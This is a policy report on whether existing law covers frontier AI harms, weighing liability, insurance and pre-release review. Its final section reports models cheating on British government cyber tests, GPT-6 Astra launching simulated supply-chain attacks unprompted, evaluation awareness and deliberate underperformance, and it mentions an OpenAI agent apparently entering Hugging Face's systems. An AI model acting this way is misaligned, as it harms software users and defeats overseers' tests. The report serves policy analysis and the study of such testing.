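Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, directs prosecutors to prioritize three statutes, which cover identity fraud (18 U.S.C. 1028), hacking (18 U.S.C. 1030) and wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343, fraud carried out by electronic communication). Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. For hacking, they generally have to show that someone knowingly or intentionally entered or damaged a computer without permission. For wire fraud, they must show intent to defraud, and a conviction can bring 20 years in prison. Victims of hacking can also sue for their losses.

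Other federal statutes forbid making or possessing biological and chemical weapons. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so the police can arrest someone who has only begun to assemble the materials, before a catastrophe happens. These statutes are less useful if investigators don't know that a plot exists.

One AI case, brought under different laws from those in the order, shows how the result can depend on the standard of proof. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, sent New Hampshire voters automated calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice before the state's January 2024 primary. The Federal Communications Commission, which needed less proof than a criminal conviction requires, fined him $6 million under rules against misleading caller identification. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

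The criminal statutes are hard to apply when no person intended the crime. The order covers anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including through AI agents. If nobody at OpenAI intended its agent to enter Hugging Face's systems in July, prosecutors would struggle to prove a hacking charge against the company or its staff. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence without proving intent, by showing that the evaluation was set up carelessly.

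### Medical devices, vehicles and finance

Some sector regulators already review AI products before sale. According to another Cato Institute article, the maker of a moderate-risk medical device unlike any already on sale typically has to give the FDA clinical data, performance tests and an explanation of how suitable controls would keep the device reasonably safe. In 2018, the FDA used this process to authorize IDx-DR, a program that checks images of the eye for damage from diabetes without a specialist's help. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics.

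The FDA's authority depends largely on what a company says its product is for. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, IBTimes UK reports. The company launched a dedicated health service in January 2026 but stresses that it doesn't replace professional care. So a narrow program can need a clinical study while a general chatbot that advises far more people does not.

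Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it proves that a defect poses an unreasonable risk. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the next month. In 2024, it agreed to pay $1.5 million because its early reports to the agency had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December. Regulation after the harm worked quickly in this case, partly because Cruise controlled every car and could update them all.

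In finance, the Cato Institute points to a 2024 notice from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, as a model for applying old rules to AI. The notice referred firms to their existing duties and created no new ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission can fine firms that mislead investors about something important. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

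Some groups that cite existing law as a reason against review also think parts of that law are too strict. a16z wants to relax the rules that require banks to validate their models, which it says keep banks from using AI against hackers. Cato suggests suspending some rules for companies that take part in supervised trials. The argument that current law makes review unnecessary is weaker if its supporters also want to loosen that law.

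### Which harms these laws reach

The table covers the general laws and sector regulators described so far.

| Body of law | Fraud | Biased hiring | Injury to a user | Misuse by a criminal | Catastrophic misuse | An AI agent acting outside its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Yes | Rarely | If the company was unfair or deceptive | Weak against the developer since the Rytr reversal | Possible in theory | Possible, if consumers are likely to be hurt |
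| Discrimination law | No | Yes | No | No | No | Only if the result is discriminatory |
| Negligence and product liability | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | Claims against developers are untested | Only after the harm, usually | Probably, if the developer was careless |
| Computer-crime, fraud and weapons statutes | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes, against the criminal | Yes, against the attacker | Only if a person had the required intent |
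| Sector regulators | In finance | No | For medical devices and vehicles | Within the sector | Little | Within the sector |

Existing laws already apply to the harms in the first three columns. NetChoice (2023), a technology industry group, made the existing-law objection with a similar list. It matched biased hiring and lending with the EEOC and state agencies, deceptive marketing with the FTC and financial regulators, and stolen intellectual property, defamation and deepfakes mainly with civil suits. The main federal review bills would not address these harms.

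The bills target the last three columns, where existing law is strong against an attacker but weak or untested against the developer that supplied the model. The law's good record in the first three columns comes largely from regulating narrower systems. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that for years before ChatGPT, regulators applied sector rules to systems that made predictions about job applicants, borrowers, tenants and people claiming benefits. A court can compare how such a system treats two groups, but it has no comparable way to measure how much a general-purpose model would help with a pathogen. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* adds that some AI harms are still only risks of future injury, which traditional liability was not designed to handle.

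### Laws written for frontier developers

When Perault made his case in January 2025, no American statute imposed safety duties specifically on frontier developers. Since then, three states have passed such laws, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models have taken effect. The Future of Privacy Forum compares the state laws' deadlines and penalties in its analysis of the June federal draft.

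| Law | Dates | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and model reports; file ownership details with the state | 72 hours | No | $3 million for a repeat violation |
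| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in spring 2026 and signed that summer | As in New York, plus protection for whistleblowers | 72 hours | Yes | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Document the model and summarize its training data; for the most powerful models, also test them, reduce serious risks and secure them | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | Not required by the Act itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

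In the states, the safety framework and the audits apply only to the largest developers. European law gives regulators the most power. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and companies that put one on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

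The incident-reporting rules come closest to covering an AI agent that acts outside its instructions, but they have gaps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, except when a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. An agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might therefore fall outside the duty to report, depending on what damage it did and whether it had hidden its actions.

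The European wording is uncertain too. Developers have to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which official guidelines say covers breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for reading the duty in light of its purpose. The wording would easily cover a model that copies itself out of its developer's servers, but it is harder to apply to an agent that enters somebody else's servers.

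### Whether federal review would duplicate them

Critics can reasonably object that a federal law would duplicate state and European requirements. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks and model reports closely resemble the ones California already requires, and its yearly compliance audit would overlap with the Illinois audit. A developer that sells in Europe must also test its most powerful models under the AI Act. Making it write up the same tests for another government would add cost without improving safety.

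Safety proponents answer that the state laws mostly require disclosure. None of the three requires developers to give officials an unreleased model or wait for their decision, and according to DLA Piper, only the Illinois law requires a third-party audit. Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify" because the state lets companies design their own precautions and has public bodies check their claims. They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and they expect many governments to want assurance that a model has passed suitable safety tests before it is deployed.

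The objection is therefore strong against more disclosure duties but much weaker against tests that no American statute requires. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would use classified knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons to examine the model itself. A developer's published framework cannot replace that review, although CAISI's voluntary tests could overlap with it considerably.

The state laws are also an awkward argument against adding federal review, because many of the critics who could cite them want Congress to override them. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state laws on model development for three years while leaving general laws in force. Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to set the rules for model development and leave harmful uses to the states. If Congress overrode the state frontier laws without replacing them, it would remove most of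 the American duties that make federal review look redundant.

### How much enforcement there has been

Federal enforcement against AI companies has been modest. The FTC announced five cases in September 2024, including one against Rytr, mostly against small companies that had made false promises about AI. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. States have sometimes gone further. The Massachusetts attorney general advised companies that consumer protection law covers AI, and in July 2025 the state reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender whose automated lending model had allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

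The AI Now Institute accepts that existing law binds AI companies, but it says that regulators lack resources and calls the penalties paltry compared with the wealth of many technology firms. The small fines above are weak evidence that penalties are too low, because most of the companies fined were also small. Some on the other side of the debate share the institute's concern about resources. Perault thinks prosecutors may need technical training to build AI cases, and a16z wants Congress to pay for more staff.

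In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Such an investigation can lead to a complaint and a binding order, or end without either. The confirmation shows that the FTC believes there are questions to investigate under existing law, but not that it has found a violation.

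The frontier laws have even less of a record. According to Fortune, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards it had promised in its own framework. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework did not require those safeguards for that model. Nine months later, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on basic questions such as how to sort the incident reports it receives. The duties under New York's law have not begun, and the European Commission could not fine a model developer until August 2026.

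## Where penalties after the harm fall short

Fines and lawsuits prevent harm only if companies expect to pay for the damage they cause, and safety proponents doubt that AI developers would expect to in the worst cases. A developer that has to pay $10 million for injuring a user will probably take more care afterwards, but one whose model helps someone start an epidemic could go bankrupt after paying for a tiny part of the damage. Its managers know this before they release the model, so they have no financial reason to guard against damage beyond what the company could pay.

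### When lawsuits work better than safety rules

The standard comparison of lawsuits and safety regulation comes from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell compares them on four factors: whether companies or officials know more about a risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that lawsuits should be the main control on ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules.

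The first factor favours lawsuits, because a developer knows how it trained its model and where the safeguards are weak. Shavell (1983) shows in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that officials who can't tell firms apart have to set one standard for all of them, based on the average risk. Safe firms then spend too much on precautions and dangerous firms too little. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes instead adjusts its precautions to the risk it knows about.

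This advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for most industries. A single standard does less damage when firms are similar, and the few frontier laboratories make similar products. Reviewers who examine each model separately can also tell a safe one from a dangerous one. And officials know some things that developers don't, such as which weaknesses in the power grid foreign hackers are looking for. Shavell models this case by dividing the harm into a part that only the firm can estimate and a part that only the regulator can. If firms underestimate the second part, they take too little care even when they would have to pay for all the harm.

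Very large harms favour safety rules because a developer may be unable to pay for the damage. Shavell notes that victims may also not sue when the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death can often produce the conversation, but the victims of a computer virus may never learn whether a model helped to write it, or which one.

Lawsuits have lower running costs than review, because courts do nothing until someone complains, while reviewers have to examine harmless models too. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that lawsuits are well suited to very rare events for this reason. The saving would be modest for frontier AI, because reviewers would have few models to examine and even the larger budgets proposed for CAISI are about $100 million a year. Lawsuits over a widespread harm are also expensive. Companies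 and insurers had spent about $70 billion on American asbestos claims by 2002, and less than half of it reached the victims.

### What a developer expects to pay

The second and third factors fit into a short formula, adapted from Shavell's 1983 model. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes a disaster, *H* the size of the harm, *d* the chance that a court makes the developer pay, and *A* the assets and insurance it could pay with. The developer's expected liability is

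*p* × *d* × min(*H*, *A*),

where min(*H*, *A*) means whichever is smaller. Society's expected loss is *p* × *H*. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages for a harm it has caused. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000, who has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one.

Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion on better safeguards that would reduce the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.5 percentage points. The developer has $50 billion in assets and insurance, and there is an 80% chance that a court would hold it liable for the disaster. The safeguards reduce society's expected loss by 0.005 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, so they are well worth buying. But they reduce the developer's expected liability by only 0.005 × 0.8 × $50 billion, or $0.2 billion, so a developer that cares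 only about money won't buy them.

The result depends heavily on how much the developer could pay.

| Assets and insurance | Saving to the developer | Does the $1 billion precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $400,000 | No |
| $5 billion | $20 million | No |
| $50 billion | $200 million | No |
| $250 billion | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| $500 billion or more | $2 billion | Yes |

The richest technology companies might reach the table's lower rows, but a start-up with $100 million would save less than a thousandth of what the precaution costs. This is a problem for size thresholds, because they exempt small firms, which the threat of a lawsuit deters least. The exemption does little harm while only rich companies can train a dangerous model. If training gets cheap enough, exempt firms will be able to release one without review and with little to lose in court.

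A company's stock-market value is a poor guide to *A*. Much of a laboratory's value is profit that investors expect in the future, and those expectations would collapse after a disaster. Companies can also put less at stake, for instance by moving a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets. In 1990, when Congress was about to remove effective limits on liability for oil spills, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would carry less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed.

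The formula applies to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Much existing law uses negligence, under which a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence. Suppose the safeguards lower the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and courts accept them as reasonable care. Buying them removes the developer's whole expected liability of 0.01 × 0.8 × $50 billion, or $0.4 billion. That is twice the saving under strict liability, but less than half the cost of the safeguards. The developer would need $125 billion at stake before the safeguards paid for themselves.

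Some precautions make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. A system for shutting down every copy of a runaway agent might reduce the damage from $500 billion to $100 billion. If the chance of the disaster is 1%, society gains $4 billion on average. A developer with $50 billion in assets gains nothing, because paying for the damage would bankrupt it either way.

Critics can fairly object that managers care about more than money. They don't want to cause an epidemic, and many of their employees would resign rather than do something reckless. But these motives would exist without any liability law, so they are a reason to trust the companies, not evidence that existing law is adequate. Competition may also weaken these motives. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who favours strong liability, concedes on LawAI's website that liability can't deal with races between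 laboratories. A court couldn't sensibly hold a laboratory liable when its progress leads rivals to take less care.

### Proving who caused the harm

The 80% chance of liability in this example is too high for some of the harms that worry safety proponents. A plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack on a city's water supply from 2% to 3%. If an attack succeeds, there is only a one-in-three chance that it would have failed or never started without the model. The victims would lose if that was their only evidence, even though the model had raised the risk by half.

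Courts could instead make the developer pay a share of the damages equal to the probability that its model caused the attack, which here is one third. Since an attack has a 3% chance of happening, the developer's expected payment would be 1% of the harm, matching the one percentage point of risk it added. California's Supreme Court did something similar in 1980 for DES, a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. Many companies had sold identical pills, so the court based each company's payment on its market share. This approach is difficult to apply to AI because nobody knows figures like the 2% and the 3%.

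A developer may have records of what an attacker asked if the model ran on the developer's servers, but not if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer. Even when the evidence is good, the developer can argue that the criminal is to blame, and courts often accept this unless the crime was foreseeable. Developers now publish reports on how criminals might misuse their models, which makes it harder for them to argue that they couldn't have foreseen a crime. State disclosure laws therefore help future plaintiffs as well as regulators.

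The criminals themselves rarely have enough money to pay for the damage a large attack causes. Shavell points out that prison can deter people who have no assets to lose. But prison will do much less to deter a hacker protected by a foreign government or a terrorist who expects to die.

### When an AI agent does the harm

If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers without anyone intending it, prosecutors will struggle to convict anyone. The hospital can still sue the company behind the agent for negligence, but that claim fails if everyone at the company took reasonable care.

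Legislators could close this gap in several ways. An employer generally has to pay when an employee injures someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and a statute could treat AI agents similarly. Congress can also make executives criminally responsible without proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a food warehouse. His fine was $250, so penalties would have to be much larger to influence an AI company. For Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends updating the legal framework for AI agents and creating a new regulator for the most advanced AI development.

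### Harms too large for damages

Damages would mean little after some disasters, even if a court found the right company liable. In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a Noema article for a general audience, Weil imagines an AI system that kills one million people. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, the loss would be about $13 trillion, or 260 times the $50 billion in the earlier example. If an AI system killed most of humanity, there would be no court to hear the case.

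Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters of this kind. Readers who think such disasters are extremely unlikely will disagree, and so will find existing law more adequate. Much of the disagreement over liability comes from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

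People who prefer lawsuits to review have proposed several ways to make lawsuits work better. These proposals would change the law, so a critic who relies on them can no longer claim that existing law is enough, but can still argue that review is unnecessary.

Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that liability should be the main way to govern frontier AI. It replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until Congress passes proper regulation. Weil would apply strict liability, as the law already does to people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he describes training and deploying advanced AI as a risky activity in itself. Strict liability would make a developer consider whether to release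 a model at all, as well as how carefully to release it. It would also spare courts from deciding which safeguards are reasonable in a field where experts disagree.

But strict liability makes a developer more likely to have to pay without increasing the amount it can pay. If the chance in the example rose from 80% to 100%, the $1 billion precaution would save the developer $250 million instead of $200 million, so the developer still wouldn't buy it.

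Compulsory insurance addresses the shortage of money. Suppose the developer had to insure against the full $500 billion. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 billion, or $4 billion, without the safeguards and $2 billion with them. Spending $1 billion on the safeguards would then save $2 billion in premiums. A developer wouldn't buy this much cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses beyond its own assets, which it would not otherwise bear.

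Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see whether the safeguards are in place. If it can't, the premium is the same for careful and careless developers, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance then leads to less care than no insurance. In his example, a utility that has to insure a nuclear plant might cut back on training its operators if the insurer can't tell how good the training is.

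An insurer would therefore need to test models, inspect security and decide how much risk a new release adds, which is much of what a government reviewer would do. Critics of government review may prefer an insurer, which would have its own money at stake and would charge more to cover a dangerous model instead of banning it. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion has no more reason than the developer to worry about harm above that amount.

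Insurance could also burden start-ups more than review would. A $2 million review costs far less than a $2 billion premium. Requiring a minimum level of assets would be even cruder. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay for the risk they create. Weil's proposal reduces the burden by basing the amount of insurance on a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his February talk there. A harmless model would need little insurance, but someone would still have to test it to find out that it was harmless.

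Insurers' limited capacity to cover losses is another obstacle. Hurricane Katrina, one of their largest losses ever, cost them roughly $100 billion in today's money, a fifth of the loss in the example.

### Weil's proposal on punitive damages

Courts sometimes award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish especially bad conduct. Weil wants courts to award them when a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money, instead of after a disaster that would bankrupt it.

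His formula for a plaintiff's award is

*N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. *E*ₚ measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when a developer prevents accidents like the plaintiff's, and *E*ₐ is the average for all compensable harms. If halving the chance of the accident also halves the catastrophic risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If it reduces the catastrophic risk by only a tenth, *E*ₚ is 0.2.

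Suppose releasing a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $1 billion. The same flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident, and there are no other compensable harms. *C*ₚ is then $100 million, *C*ₜ is $1 million and the last fraction is 1, so the award is $100 billion. Because the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the developer's expected payment is $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

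A developer with $50 billion could pay only half of that award. Even so, its expected payment would be about $500 million, compared with at most $5 million if it had to pay only after the catastrophe. If the small accident were ten times as likely, the award would be $10 billion and the developer could pay it in full. The proposal therefore works best when catastrophes usually come after many smaller accidents.

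Weil recognises that some catastrophes may come without smaller accidents as a warning, in which case his method fails. He also concedes, in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk, so he gives great weight to how closely the accidents and that risk are related.

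American courts would probably resist awards this large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the $100 billion award is 1,000 times the compensation. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, though a statute could relax that requirement more easily than the constitutional limit on size. Juries would still have to estimate *N*, the probability and size of something that has never happened. Government reviewers would have to make the same estimate, but they can ask for more tests before the release, while a jury has only the evidence that survives the accident.

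### What the nuclear industry does

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the closest American precedent for insuring against a catastrophe. Private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents, and companies wouldn't build reactors without cover. Today the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, bringing the total available to roughly $16 billion. The act limits the industry's liability to that total, and Congress would decide how to handle any further losses.

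A similar pool for AI developers would give victims much more money, but by itself it would do less to make each developer careful. If five laboratories promised $50 billion each, the victims of a disaster could collect $250 billion, but the laboratory that caused it would still lose only its own $50 billion. The laboratories would have a reason to monitor one another, since they would share the bill. The nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although fear of tougher regulation was also a motive.

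Critics of review can't easily cite Price-Anderson as an alternative, because American reactors also need a federal licence before they operate, and inspectors visit them throughout their lives. The $16 billion is also small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima disaster will cost more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion.

### What insurers cover and legislators propose

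Insurers grew more cautious about AI in late 2025. The Financial Times reported in November that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business policies. Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude the most severe attacks by governments since 2023. Specialist insurers do sell cover for AI errors, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information.

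In October 2025, the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay for 0.06% of the losses from a $500 billion disaster. Insurers' caution means that the insurance part of *A* is small, and that Congress couldn't simply order developers to buy a catastrophe policy now. It doesn't prove that AI is dangerous, because insurers also avoid risks that they can't price.

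The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then, and Durbin is retiring. The incoming Democratic majority may try again. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Democrats may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, but it names no bill. The duty of care in the Senate's bipartisan talks would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan. That could help victims who now struggle to show that a developer owed them any duty. The September draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so its effect on lawsuits would depend on whether it left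 state injury law alone.

The European Union has gone further with a revised product liability law that covers software and doesn't require proof of carelessness. It applies to products that go on sale after December 8, 2026. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove fully, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. This makes causation easier to prove, but only for individuals who suffer harm such as injury, property damage or lost data. A business that loses money in a cyberattack can't use the law.

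Some legislators would reduce liability for developers that meet a safety standard, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Schwartzstein and Shleifer give the economic case in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013). Courts make mistakes, so even careful firms can't be sure of winning, and some will stay out of a useful business. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that risk if firms that comply face smaller penalties or none. On this argument, a start-up might be better off with a review that protects it from lawsuits than with no review and the risk of an unpredictable verdict.

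In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for California's expert group, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call safe harbours a risky bet while nobody knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. A developer that had passed its review would have no reason to fix a danger that the reviewers missed. In Shavell's 1983 model, it is also better in many cases to keep both lawsuits and regulation. If the threat of lawsuits is weak but still influences some firms, officials can set a lower safety standard than they would need without it, because the riskiest firms will do more than the standard requires. Lawsuits add nothing only when firms have so little to lose that they ignore the threat.

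### Where existing law is enough

The formula also gives the share of society's expected loss that a developer would bear for different harms. The table compares a developer with $50 billion to a start-up with $100 million. It assumes an 80% chance of liability when victims can trace the harm to a model and 20% when they can't easily do so.

| Harm | Developer with $50 billion | Start-up with $100 million |
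|---|---|---|
| $10 million injury to a user, traceable | 80% | 80% |
| $1 billion cyberattack, traceable | 80% | 8% |
| $1 billion cyberattack, hard to trace | 20% | 2% |
| $500 billion disaster, traceable | 8% | 0.016% |
| $500 billion disaster, hard to trace | 2% | 0.004% |

Critics are right that existing law can mostly deal with the harms in the first row. Fraud, biased hiring and injuries to individual users have identifiable victims, and most developers can afford to compensate them. If enforcement is weak, hiring more staff and clarifying who is liable would help more than examining every frontier model. The objection is also fairly convincing for a billion-dollar accident that victims can trace to a large developer.

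The argument that penalties after the harm are enough fails for harms that would cost far more than any developer could pay. It is also weak for attacks that nobody can trace and for damage that agents cause when nobody has been careless. Strict liability could cover much of the damage from agents, and punitive damages might help with catastrophes that give some warning, but neither is yet part of the law for frontier AI. Critics who oppose review for catastrophic harms therefore need a different argument, such as that reviewers would miss the dangers or that a lighter rule would catch them just as well.

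## Whether review or a lighter substitute would catch the dangers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and publishes many of its findings, so there is some evidence on what reviewers would catch. Like CAISI, it depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

### What government testers do and find

Testers try to learn what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold and whether it follows its instructions. To measure its abilities, they usually have the developer switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, since an attacker might get around them. AISI's cyber tests start with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

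AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests of Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time at expert capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also set it a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

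Officials can learn from these results that Mythos can take over a small, weakly defended network once an attacker has a way in. They can't learn how it would do against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The samples are also small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the test can't show whether Mythos is better at this than GPT-5.5.

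AISI later tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install, without being asked to. AISI reported on September 28 that Astra did this in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

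In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI's checks flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be right, since a model may behave better in ordinary coding and worse in an unfiltered hacking exercise. But officials who saw only OpenAI's figures would have missed the worse behaviour in the hacking exercise, which is a good argument for having outsiders design some of the tests.

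OpenAI reported the British finding in its safety document for Astra and released the model with broader monitoring for misbehaviour. Officials with the power to block releases could have held it back. It is less clear whether they should have, because customers got a version with its filters on.

Testing has also led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws after its launch, so the case is better evidence for continued testing than for delaying release.

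### What the tests can miss

Neil Chilson bases his warning about a false sense of security on the variety of ways people use AI. In Out of Control, he contrasts models with pills, which companies design and test for a specific use. He is right that no laboratory can try every use, but the main review bills would have officials look for a few dangerous abilities, and a model that can break into a network in a laboratory can probably do it elsewhere. So a test that finds a danger is much more informative than one that finds nothing.

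A failed capability test can be poor evidence that a model is safe. An official who took Mythos's April result as reassurance about power stations would have been wrong by mid-May. In April the model failed AISI's other cyber range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute cautioned that the model had got stuck in the office-computer part of the exercise, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company-network attack in 6 of 10.

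Results also depend on how much computing power testers use. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at the cap. An attacker who used more tokens could get better performance from the same model.

Reviewers can also miss misbehaviour simply because it is rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Astra had 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, so *q* is about one in 1,600. A reviewer who ran 1,000 similar tasks would have a 47% chance of seeing at least one case, and one who ran 5,000 would have a 96% chance. At that rate, the model would misbehave about 630 times in every million tasks customers gave it.

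Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. OpenAI calls this evaluation awareness and names it as a limit on what its results for Astra can show. Tests of ability are less affected, though a model could in principle do badly on purpose, and AISI has studied ways to detect that.

Models also try to cheat on tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models the institute checked, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules of its cyber tests. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A tester who counts only the final answers will overrate a cheating model's hacking skill and overlook its dishonesty.

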